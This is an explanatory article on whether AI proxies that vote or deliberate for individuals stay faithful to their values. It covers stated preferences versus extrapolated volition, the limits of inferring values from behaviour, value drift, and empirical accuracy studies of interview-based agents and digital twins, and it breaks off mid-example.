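# Whether AI proxies keep a person's values: fidelity, drift and extrapolated volition

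## What an AI proxy is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes, decides or deliberates in place of a particular person, the *represented person*. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, trace proposals to predict a citizen's views by algorithm back to at least 2018. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since made such systems practical to build. Proxies are attractive mainly because citizens, shareholders and tenants have a formal say in far more decisions than they have time to study. A proxy that had learned their views could cast the votes they now leave unused.

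Whether those votes would really be theirs depends on the proxy's *value fidelity*, meaning how closely its decisions follow from the represented person's own values, including in situations the person never spoke about. Most of the difficulty lies in those situations. A system that only repeated old answers would be easy to build but nearly useless, because people want a proxy for questions they have not answered yet.

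### Mediating, simulating and representing

AI can enter a group decision as a mediator between people who are present, as a simulation of people for research, or as the representative of someone absent. Only the representative is a proxy, but all three use many of the same methods and people often confuse them.

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In groups of about five, people each spend five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question such as lowering the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and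 a ranked-choice voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the statements themselves, write critiques of the top-ranked one, and rank a revised set.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by giving one member of each of 75 six-person groups the mediator's job, with a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin. The machine's statements were also longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length. Groups ended up less divided than they began, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

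According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus, as the Habermas Machine does, may conflict with deliberation itself, because Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of good discourse and never as the goal that should structure it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes the more practical limit that the machine gives participants no information about the issue and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

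The Habermas Machine contains something very like a proxy, a model that predicts each person's ranking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, credit this simulated election, more than any other part of the system, with producing statements that groups endorsed. But the participants still take part themselves. If the model misjudges one of them, that person gets a worse draft and can criticise it or vote it down.

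Simulations use models in place of people. In 2023 Park and colleagues filled a small game town with characters run by language models and watched how they behaved. Companies such as Simile and Aaru now build "digital twins", models that use data about a person or a population to reproduce what they might say or do. The purpose is usually to test a hypothesis or a policy, so errors about individuals matter little if they cancel out across the sample. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) object that the people being simulated cannot see, approve or correct what their digital twins say.

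A representative acts for a named person who is absent, and its vote counts as that person's vote. A person whose representative misrepresents them loses their say, even if such mistakes cancel out across a population. Low and colleagues cite a formal definition by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which an agent represents someone if it reaches the same collective outcome that the person would have reached by taking part. Read literally, this test is easy to pass in a large electorate, because misrepresenting one voter almost never changes the result. Value fidelity is stricter because it applies to each decision the proxy makes. Even perfect fidelity would not settle whether the proxy has the authority to act for the person. Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that being able to predict someone's preference does not give you their mandate.

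### Where proxies might act

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a proxy that works through a long list of ballot measures. It follows the voter's past votes and conversations where they clearly indicate a position, and asks the voter where they don't. The essay treats a proxy that casts the ballot itself as far more speculative than one that helps the voter decide. Nearly 5% of UK voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). Those chatbots were advisers rather than proxies, because the voters still filled in their own ballots.

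Company votes may be an easier place to start. People who own shares through a mutual fund generally leave the voting to the fund's manager, who knows little about what they want. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative, with voting power in proportion to the money invested. Vanguard (2026) already offers a cruder option, which lets investors pick a voting policy for their portion of a fund, and more than half a million have done so. Fulay and colleagues imagine an investor who backs climate proposals in general but makes exceptions for the industry they work in. A proxy might match those preferences, which no ready-made policy will do.

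The third use is speaking in a public deliberation. Agents already do this on Habermolt, a platform where each user's agent interviews them and then contributes opinions and rankings on their behalf.

### Faithful to what?

Suppose a town must vote on whether a company may build a data centre beside the river, and one resident has left the vote to a proxy. If asked today, the resident would say yes, because the town needs the money. After a weekend of public hearings about water and electricity bills, they would say no. If they knew everything the building would do to the river and the town over thirty years, they might say yes again, or they might want something not on the ballot, such as a smaller building further from the river.

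Votes like this are now common. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local data-centre measures on US ballots on 3 November 2026, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

How the proxy should vote depends on what it has to be faithful to. The resident's *stated preference* is what they say or choose now, without further thought, and by that standard the proxy should vote yes. This standard is the easiest to check, since somebody can ask the resident. It also respects the resident's authority over their own vote, even when they are uninformed. But a stated preference can shift with the wording of the question. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a poll in which 49% of Kamala Harris voters supported building more data centres across the country. Support was 28% when the question described a push by Donald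 Trump to develop AI models by building them. The second wording added both Trump and AI, so the drop can't be attributed to Trump alone. In Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected a measure meant to slow such projects. The man who had led the campaign for it complained about how the town had described it on the ballot, saying "even I would've voted no" (The Straits Times, *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*).

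A *considered judgement* is what the person actually concludes after getting information, hearing arguments and having time to think. By this standard the proxy should vote no. Considered judgements probably often differ from first answers, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments frequently updated their views within a session of about an hour. First answers may also rest on very little knowledge. In the poll that Plautz and Marshall describe, roughly a quarter of respondents did not know what a data centre is or got its main function wrong.

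But a resident forms a considered judgement only if somebody holds the hearings and the resident goes to them, and that judgement may depend on who testifies. Plautz and Marshall report that, of the people who had said they could support a local data centre, 48% would oppose it if it added $25 to their monthly energy bill. By contrast, the Rainey Center, a policy group that blames opposition to data centres on misinformation, found that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern centres recycle their water. The group was testing messages, so the figure probably shows the effect of a favourable fact in isolation. Still, two weekends of honest hearings with different witnesses could lead the same resident to different conclusions.

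*Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish to be. This involves more than adding facts. A resident who wishes they cared more about the people downstream might vote differently on the same evidence if they did. No hearing, however long, would show what this idealised resident would choose, so nobody can directly check a proxy's claim to act on extrapolated volition. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), as the goal for a very advanced AI. CEV is what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.

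Fulay and colleagues include both in their list of requirements. "Voting preference fidelity" is how accurately the AI captures and carries out what shareholders prefer, and "preference quality" is whether those preferences are the ones shareholders would have after learning about a proposal and reasoning it through. They hope that AI representatives will first do well on fidelity and later provide quality too. On many votes, the two will lead to the same choice. In the river case they do not, and the proxy has only one vote to cast. If it votes yes, as the resident would today, it acts as what political theorists call a delegate. A trustee would instead vote for what it judged best for the resident.

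### How a language model arrives at someone's vote

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. To write a paragraph, it picks a word, adds it to the text and computes again. Developers make a model by running it over an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further for a particular job, often using people's ratings of its output. For the Habermas Machine, developers started with a model that could only predict the next word, then trained one copy to draft statements and another to predict rankings.

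*Conditioning* a model on a person means making its predictions depend on that person's record. The simplest method is to put the record in the text before the question. The model receives the resident's interview and past votes, then the wording of the data-centre measure, and computes the probability that this resident votes yes, written P(yes | record, measure), where the bar means "given". Everyone's proxy uses the same model with a different record. The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numbers by training it further on people's past decisions. Fulay and colleagues expect that this could be more accurate, but warn that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals might do badly on anything else.

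The fund still has to turn these probabilities into votes, and its method affects the result. Suppose the model predicts that each of a hundred investors with equal stakes has a 60% chance of approving a proposal. The fund gets 60% support if it adds up the probabilities, but 100% if it first rounds each investor to their more likely answer.

The *model default* is the answer a model gives when it is told nothing about any person. It comes from the training text and from whatever the developers did afterwards. Giving the model a record of a person does not necessarily remove this default. In one deliberation on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on the person they spoke for. Low and colleagues take such uniformity as a hint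 that the agents were expressing the model's own leanings instead of their users' views, though a shared opening can also come from the model's writing style.

Defaults make fidelity harder to measure. If the default on data centres is no, and the resident would also have said no, the proxy would get the vote right even if it used nothing about the resident. A matching vote is therefore weak evidence of fidelity by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the vote also changed when the proxy were given the record of a resident with different values.

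### Mistakes, drift and changes of mind

*Extrapolation error* is the gap between what a proxy infers for a new situation and what the person would decide, by whichever standard one has chosen. Suppose the resident has opposed a quarry and a bypass, and the proxy infers that they will also oppose the data centre. The inference is wrong by the standard of the resident's stated preference but correct by that of their considered judgement, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. So nobody can say how often a proxy errs without first settling what it should be faithful to. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a proxy may extrapolate wrongly from one answer to another, and suggests that it check its guesses with the voter as often as the voter likes.

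*Value drift* is a growing gap between proxy and person over time, whether the proxy or the person has changed. Change Research (2026) found that 65% of US voters supported building data centres across the country in March 2025, 45% in December and roughly 36% in April 2026. A proxy still relying on a March 2025 interview, even if it was accurate then, would have been out of date for many voters by April 2026.

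Keeping up with a person's general outlook would not have been enough either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months of 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Both surveys give totals, so they show how far the public shifted but not which people changed their views. The proxy can change too, for instance when a developer replaces the underlying model or when the proxy rewrites its notes on the person.

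A change of mind by the resident becomes drift only if the proxy fails to follow it. Low and Duys point out that an agent may have misunderstood its user or the user may have moved on, and that either way the user must be able to revise what it said for them. The two cases look the same to an observer, since in both a person objects to a vote made in their name. But if the proxy misread the resident from the start, its earlier votes were probably wrong too, and somebody should review them. If the resident has changed their mind, the old votes can stand. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what the resident thought at the time, but people use a proxy precisely for questions on which they never gave a view.

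A resident deciding whether to hand over their vote would want to know several things:

- How does a proxy learn a person's values, and what does the record leave open?
- How often does it match the person on questions it has not seen?
- Should it repeat the person's choices or use its own judgement on their behalf?
- Can it work out where a weekend of hearings would have taken them?
- What makes proxy and person come apart over the years, and who would notice and put it right?
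- How does extrapolating one person's volition differ from extrapolating everyone's, and are the values that result still the person's own?
- How far does the evidence justify trusting a proxy with any of this?

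## How a proxy learns a person's values, and what the record leaves open

To build a proxy, a developer collects a record of the person, stores it in a form the model can use, and has the model make decisions based on it. Longer records and better models generally help. But a record of choices alone, however long, is consistent with very different sets of values, some of which would lead to opposite votes on the next question.

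### From a record to a vote

Past votes are the easiest data to collect because they already exist. A questionnaire can cover issues the person has never voted on. Interviews and messages also contain some of the person's reasons, although people writing messages leave out what the reader already knows.

The developer can put all this in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, or use it for fine-tuning. A system can also keep written notes on the person, as agents on Habermolt do, but later decisions can't draw on anything the notes leave out. A resident can read a prompt or notes and correct mistakes, but can't do that with the billions of numbers inside a fine-tuned model.

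The most transparent way to get a decision out of a record is to fit a formula to the person's choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney when only one is available. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. From a participant's choices they could estimate a weight β for each feature F, and the odds that the participant would pick patient A over patient B were then

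ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

The model multiplies the difference between the patients on each feature by the weight the person gives that feature, then adds up the results. The further the total is above zero, the more likely the person is to choose A.

A language model can use an interview or an angry letter about a bypass, but it has no such list of weights, so nobody can look up how much weight it gave the river.

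### What a representative has to get right

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) consider it too strict to require that an agent standing in for a person make the same statements as that person, with the same probabilities, in every situation, because a difference in wording would count as a failure even if the content were the same. They also consider this requirement incomplete, because in a process with several rounds a small early difference can grow into a large one.

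They compare outcomes instead. A *mechanism*, written τ, is whatever turns people's contributions into a result, such as a vote count or the Habermas Machine. Let π\* be the behaviour of the real participants, and π̃ the behaviour of the group once agents have replaced one or more of them. Run the mechanism both ways, and work out how much the participants would value the result ω on average. The gap between the agents and the people is

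max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

where Q gives each participant's payoff from a result, E is the average over many runs, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. Perfect representatives score zero.

The "max" takes the worst case over a class of mechanisms, so a proxy can't pass just because one vote rarely matters in a large electorate. If the class includes a meeting where the resident has the casting vote, a wrong vote there would change the result, and the proxy would fail. Whether a proxy passes therefore depends heavily on which mechanisms someone chooses to include.

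Jarrett and colleagues' experiment used the model that drafts group statements in the Habermas Machine. Their data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, who wrote opinions on a question and then criticised a draft statement. The agents had to write these critiques on people's behalf. In training, a language model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers then adjusted the model to make the person's actual critique more probable. No person or question in the test set appeared in training. The training therefore taught the model how to write a critique for somebody, but its only information about each person in the test set came from the prompt.

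Models with this training assigned higher probability to people's real critiques than models without it, and a model with 30 billion parameters did better than one with 1 billion. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model made the same point in its critique. The smaller trained model only praised the draft, and the models without this training questioned whether there should be a tax at all.

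When agents wrote the critiques for a whole group, the final statement had about the same predicted value to participants as the one based on their real critiques, provided the agents had been through the training. Another language model made these predictions, and no participant rated the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test of a representative.

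The results for replacing just one person are more worrying. Predicted payoffs still fell when the agent was untrained, but a language model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between good and bad agents. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the mediator disregards critiques that don't fit with the others. If so, people with unusual views, who probably have the most to lose from a bad representative, could have one without anyone being able to tell from the outcome.

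The agents also had an easier job than a voting proxy would. They had already read the person's opinion on the question under discussion and only had to predict what that person would say about a draft. A proxy in the data-centre vote would also have to predict the person's opinion.

### Two residents with the same voting record

Suppose the proxy's only evidence is two of the resident's past votes, one approving a warehouse and one rejecting a quarry. Each proposal has one score for its effect on jobs and another for its effect on the river, and a negative score means harm. The proxy considers two explanations: the resident gives jobs and the river equal weight, or gives the river twice the weight of jobs.

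| Proposal | Jobs | River | Total with equal weights (1, 1) | Total if the river counts double (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse (approved) | 3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Quarry (rejected) | 1 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Data centre (new) | 4 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Both explanations fit the record perfectly, but they predict opposite votes on the data centre. Many other explanations fit too. If jobs have a weight of 1 and the river has a weight of *w*, the resident approves the warehouse when *w* is below 3 and rejects the quarry when *w* is above 1/3, so any *w* between 1/3 and 3 fits the record. The resident would approve the data centre if *w* is below 4/3 and reject it if *w* is above 4/3, so the record is consistent with either vote.

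If the proxy turned these totals into probabilities as the kidney formula does, it would put the chance of a yes at 73% under equal weights and 12% if the river counted double. A proxy that thought the two explanations equally likely would put it at a little over 42%. The resident might be quite sure of their answer, even though that estimate makes them look undecided.

More votes can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the resident had also voted on a small factory that scored 1 for jobs and −1 for the river. A yes would mean *w* is below 1, so the proxy could predict a yes on the data centre. A no would leave *w* between 1 and 3, and the proxy still couldn't predict the data centre vote.

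### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

The example assumed that the resident's votes follow from their values, but real people misread ballots, copy their neighbours and neglect the distant future. To learn values rather than just predict votes, a proxy has to infer both what the person values and how well they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can determine both.

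One formal model describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The *reward function* R gives the value of each action in each situation, by the person's own values. The *planner* p turns R into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π completely, for any reward function there is a planner that produces π from it, namely the planner that outputs π no matter what reward function it receives.

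So three different descriptions fit every vote that the resident who rejected the quarry will ever cast. The resident might care about the river and vote sensibly, might want the river ruined and always vote against their own wishes, or might want nothing and vote out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the second and third descriptions, though nobody would take them seriously, can't be ruled out as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying p to R gives π, so a few more lines turn the pair's shortest program into one for a person with no wants whose planner just outputs π. The person with no wants is therefore never much more complex than the simplest alternative. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the resident who hates the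 river. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program barely grows.

The sensible description is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to spell out the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need many facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible description is longer, since nobody has formally defined what makes a description sensible.

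They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances from her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his very confident play as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Most people could tell which goal she had by watching her play other hands, but only because they already assume a lot about how people think.

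One objection is that a similar argument seems to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the starting conditions of the universe, yet physicists separate them well enough. The argument may be flawed, or physicists may also rely on more than simplicity.

How much this result matters for a proxy depends on what the proxy must be faithful to. If it must reproduce the resident's stated preferences, it only needs to predict π, and every pair predicts the same votes. If it must vote as the resident would without their mistakes, it needs to know which votes were mistakes, and the pairs differ completely on that. A proxy that accepted the pair in which the resident hates the river would "correct" their votes by voting for the quarry.

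### Assuming how people go wrong

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A developer can build such assumptions into a proxy. For instance, assuming that people seldom vote against everything they want is enough to rule out the interpretation that the resident hates the river.

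Machine learning researchers usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and make random errors. The kidney formula rests on this assumption. But many human errors are systematic. Suppose the resident cares about the river's future but tends to overlook any harm more than ten years away. A proxy that assumed random error would conclude that the resident doesn't care about the river's future, and would become more confident with each vote.

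Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that modelling a systematically irrational person as noisily rational sometimes led to inferences so bad that it would have been better to keep the initial guess and ignore the behaviour. But a correct model of the person's irrationality made it possible to learn more than a perfectly rational person's behaviour could reveal. A perfectly rational person may do the same thing under several different reward functions, and a bias can make their behaviour differ between those cases.

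*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether a system could learn the biases too. It used a deliberately easy setting, where the system first saw behaviour in tasks whose reward was known and so only had to learn the planner. Even this was very difficult. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required planning with a neural network, which did so much worse than an exact but slightly wrong model of rationality that the gain disappeared.

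Assumptions about human reasoning narrow the set of possible values, and any practical proxy will need some. But the record can't show that these assumptions are right, so whoever picks them has some influence over what the proxy concludes the resident values.

### When a concept comes apart

Suppose the proxy has learned that the river counts double. It still has to decide how to score the data centre's effect on the river. The quarry was easy to score because it would make everything about the river worse, with dirtier water, fewer fish and nobody wanting to swim. The data centre would keep the water clean but take so much of it for cooling that the river would run low every August. If "the river" means clean water, the score might be −1, and the total is 4 − 2 = +2. If it means a full river, the score might be −3, and the total is 4 − 6 = −2, which changes the vote even though the weights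 are the same.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when a concept that was clear in familiar cases divides into several because the situation changes or somebody describes the world in more detail. One of his examples is honour, which people once treated as a single thing covering integrity, reputation, the privileges of rank, and chastity. An instruction to protect a family's honour made sense while these went together, but someone who tried to follow it today would have to choose among them.

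Sometimes the proxy lacks a detail that the resident could supply at once. The resident may have always meant a river that children can swim in, for example, and the proxy should ask. In other cases, the resident has never had a reason to distinguish a clean river from a full one, and being asked makes them form a view. If the proxy guessed, it would be inventing that view for them.

Armstrong suggests dealing with such breaks as they come up instead of trying to define every concept perfectly in advance. An AI could respond to them by acting cautiously or asking for feedback. This seems sensible for a proxy, since it only has to handle the ballots that arise. But the proxy has to notice that a concept has broken down, and the available measures of a model's uncertainty will miss some cases, likely those where the proxy applies an old concept with full confidence.

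### The same question on another day

Asking the resident works less well if their answer depends on the day. In the kidney study, participants could take up to five sessions of 60 choices each within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and the researchers reordered the patients and their features so that people would not recognise the repeats. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had earlier reported instability in a smaller group, who faced the same kidney choices on ten occasions over two weeks.

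People changed their answers less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted or when their own estimated weights put the two patients close to a tie. To find out whether *w* is above or below 4/3, a proxy should ask about a proposal near that boundary. But if the resident's weight is close to 4/3, that is the kind of question they are most likely to answer differently next week.

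Some participants also seemed to change how they weighed the features from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 people whose answers and estimated weights were both less stable than the median with 147 people for whom both were more stable. They trained a separate model on each person's choices, and error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. Predictions for that group also generally got worse as the training data aged.

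The reasons people changed are much harder to establish. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. Perhaps they were working out what mattered to them, in which case a proxy should follow their later answers. They may also have been tired, in which case the early answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using choices alone, even choices collected over several sessions, and that future studies should ask people for their reasons.

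### Recording reasons as well as choices

A resident's yes vote looks the same whether they want jobs for the town or gave in to pressure from an employer. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences in general have this problem, because a ranking of options mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leaves out the reasons behind it.

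They don't think writing values down in ordinary language is enough either. An AI that has been told to be helpful still has to decide what that means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. People also answer questions about their values with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a worked-out position or just show which political side they belong to. After a long conversation with an AI, it is also hard to tell a person's own values from the suggestions they accepted.

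Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, structured records that limit what can count as a value and connect values to the reasons for them. In the version they describe in most detail, by Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and not merely a means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because the Bible says so. On reflection, they were paying attention to things like whether she would have a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience.

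If a record like this showed that the resident looks at whether children can still swim in the river, the proxy would have a reason to count a low river in August as a serious harm, even though no earlier vote had involved a low river. The record might also settle what a change in the resident's answer means, if the resident could say what they had started or stopped paying attention to.

However, limiting what counts as a value can leave important reasons out of the record. Edelman and colleagues would leave out acquiring wealth, for example, because it is a means to other ends. But the resident's main reason to support the data centre is that the town needs the money. A good interviewer would ask what the money is for and might hear about the school or the clinic, while a poor one would drop the reason and give the river too much weight in the record. People's accounts of their own reasons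 also aren't always accurate. Keswani and colleagues found discrepancies between the importance participants said they gave to features and the importance their choices implied.

The evidence that thick records help is limited. After the interviews, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and combined the answers into a "moral graph" that shows which values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This result is encouraging for group decisions, but it isn't evidence that a proxy with this kind of record would predict a person's votes any better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

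Jarrett and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence, although their records were ordinary text. They gave each agent a person's opinion on the current question and varied what other information it had about them. Agents did best with the person's written opinions and critiques on other questions. They did much worse with only demographic details or only a list of positions such as "agree" and "strongly disagree", and adding demographic details to the written opinions made very little difference. So text that contains reasons seems to be more useful than bare positions. But it also contains the person's vocabulary and tone, and the comparison scored how well the model predicted the words of the person's next critique. A model that had learned someone's style would score higher even if it had learned nothing about their values. Counting correct votes would avoid this problem.

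## How closely proxies match individuals on questions they have not seen

To test a proxy, researchers can ask a person new questions, have the proxy answer the same ones, and compare the answers. Several teams have done this with hundreds or thousands of people. The proxies often score well, but so does a prediction that ignores the person and gives the average answer. In most of the datasets where researchers compared the two, the average answer did better.

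### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story, work, family and political views, using a script from an earlier project. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a large American survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

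A language model then predicted each person's answers to 150 GSS questions. It received the interview, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both, but the researchers always removed the survey answers it had to predict. They also dropped 27 questions that closely resembled ones in the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these results:

| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers matched |
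| --- | --- |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Other papers often give the study's accuracy as 85% or 86%. Those figures come from earlier versions, which used an older model, GPT-4o, and reported *normalised accuracy*, the model's score divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In one of those versions, the interview agents matched 65.67% of answers and people repeated 79.53% of theirs, so the normalised accuracy was 83%. Adding the survey answers raised it to 86%. The best of the newer results has a normalised accuracy of about 92%.

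Some adjustment for inconsistency is fair, because a proxy can't be expected to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But dividing by people's consistency raises every score, including those of predictions that use nothing about the person. Giving everyone the most common answer would have a normalised accuracy of about 75%. A more informative measure is how far a proxy gets from the raw accuracy of that method, 59.3%, towards the rate at which people repeat their own answers, 79.5%. Demographic details add about one of those twenty points, the interview about ten, and the interview and survey together more than thirteen.

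A proxy can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who says yes to a question nine times out of ten will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The two-hour interviews were probably longer than necessary. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

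Many GSS questions ask about facts, which interviews tend to reveal more readily than opinions. The researchers had Opus 5.5 check 200 of the transcripts, and it judged that participants had stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. For example, one participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, so it is easy to infer that they have no supervisor at work. A ballot proxy mostly has to predict attitudes, and the person's answers to other survey questions were more useful for that than the interview.

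In games about money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the agents also did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with the full record were off by 0.29, while the average was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when they have something to gain.

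Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which sells digital twins, and a fourth owns part of it. A fifth co-founded another simulation company. They collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a team led from Columbia University (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested digital twins on questions that had much less to do with their records. The team started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1, acting as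 each person's twin, answered the same questions.

The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

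| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No record | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of 14 demographic details raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation improved, but Peng and colleagues point out that it is still only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

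Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. The second pair puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off. A proxy that gets the order right could still cast the wrong vote if its answer falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

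Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins stayed too close to the model's default. Twin answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answer was on average closer to the model's answer without the person's record (a distance of 0.175) than to the person's own answer (0.252). Another distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of a model given only the person's demographics (0.132).

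The third distortion, representation bias, matters most for fairness. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. If everyone in a town voted by proxy, the proxies would probably misrepresent poorer and less educated residents more often, along with those whose politics or religious attendance were further from the middle.

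The other two distortions push answers in particular directions. Twins had ideological biases. For example, they were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their owners were. They were also hyper-rational, answering factual questions almost perfectly when their owners did not and often avoiding human reasoning mistakes. They reproduced one well-known bias in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed test of the same bias, probably because the model's training text included descriptions of the classic experiment.

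These distortions depend partly on the record and the model. When Park and colleagues repeated some of the tests, agents given only demographic details matched a generic model 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap between the best and worst predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, and the gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2. Neither remaining gap was larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But the richer records did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games.

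### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be accurate and still contain little about its owner. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The *item mean* is the average human answer to the question. The *person signal* is how far a person's answers tend to be above or below average across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* is the stable part of their answer to this question that neither the item mean nor the person signal explains. *Noise* is the part that changes when they answer the same question on another day.

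Suppose three residents say how strongly they support charging companies for river water, on a scale from 0 to 100.

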